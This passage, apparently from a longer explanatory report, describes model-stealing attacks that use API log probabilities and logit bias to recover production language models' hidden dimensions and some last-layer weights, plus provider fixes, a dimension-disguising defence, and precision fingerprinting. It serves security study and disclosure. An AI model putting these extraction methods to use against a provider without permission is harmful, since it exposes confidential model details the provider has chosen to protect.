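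Commercial APIs didn't return all the scores. Some did return the log probabilities of the five most likely tokens and let customers raise or lower a token's score, a feature called logit bias. By raising different tokens into the top five, the researchers could work out the rest. OpenAI gave them permission to test five of its models:

| Model | Hidden dimension | Approximate cost of finding it |
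|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Not published | $200 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Not published | $800 |

OpenAI confirmed that all five answers were exactly right and asked the researchers not to publish the last two. Finlayson and colleagues independently published an estimate of about 4,096 for gpt-3.5-turbo and put the cost at less than $1,000.

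If an attacker expected the hidden dimension to be a multiple of 128 up to 16,384, learning its value would provide seven bits of information. That is more than the attacker would get from correctly identifying the model in a list of 20, and it doesn't require the model to be on a list. The 2018 GPU spy also recovered a single number, but only for a small test program and with some errors.

For ada and babbage, the researchers also recovered the last layer's weights, up to a transformation that the method can't determine. The GPU attacks described here recovered no weights.

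The API attack doesn't reveal the number of layers, and Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend it beyond the last layer. The width it recovers gives a rough idea of a model's size. For example, the LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters has a hidden dimension of 4,096, and the one with 65 billion has 8,192. But a mixture of experts can have many more parameters at the same width. Unlike a spy on the same GPU, which doesn't need to query the victim, the API attack needs an interface that reveals information about the scores, so it can't be used on a network that a company uses only internally.

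### How providers responded

Carlini and colleagues notified the affected companies in December 2023. A web post with the same title as their paper, *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), reports that Google changed its API after a 90-day disclosure period and that OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. Both companies limited how customers could combine logit bias with log probabilities. A user in the OpenAI forum thread *Logit_bias does not work now* noticed that logit bias still affected which tokens the model chose but no longer altered the reported probabilities.

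This made the attack more expensive but still possible. The researchers had estimated that access to both features made the attack ten times cheaper, but they could recover scores from logit bias alone. Providers that had never offered logit bias, such as Anthropic, weren't vulnerable.

The paper also suggests disguising the hidden dimension. The provider adds extra columns to the last layer's matrix and feeds them small random numbers that barely affect the answers. In a test, this made GPT-2 Small appear to have 1,024 dimensions. The method resembles the layer widening used to mislead GPU spies, but the API provider has to disguise only the scores it returns, not the running time or memory traffic.

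Finlayson and colleagues were less eager to close the leak. The possible scores form a pattern specific to each model, so customers could use it to check which model they are paying for and detect unannounced changes. They argue that providers might keep the feature to build trust.

Log probabilities still reveal technical details. *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, by Zhang, Rando and colleagues, shows that 20 log probabilities from one API call are enough to identify the number format behind a model's scores. They found that GPT-4 used 32-bit numbers, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 used a 16-bit format. The number format is much less sensitive than the hidden dimension, but the method doesn't need logit bias, so the 2024 restrictions wouldn't have stopped it.
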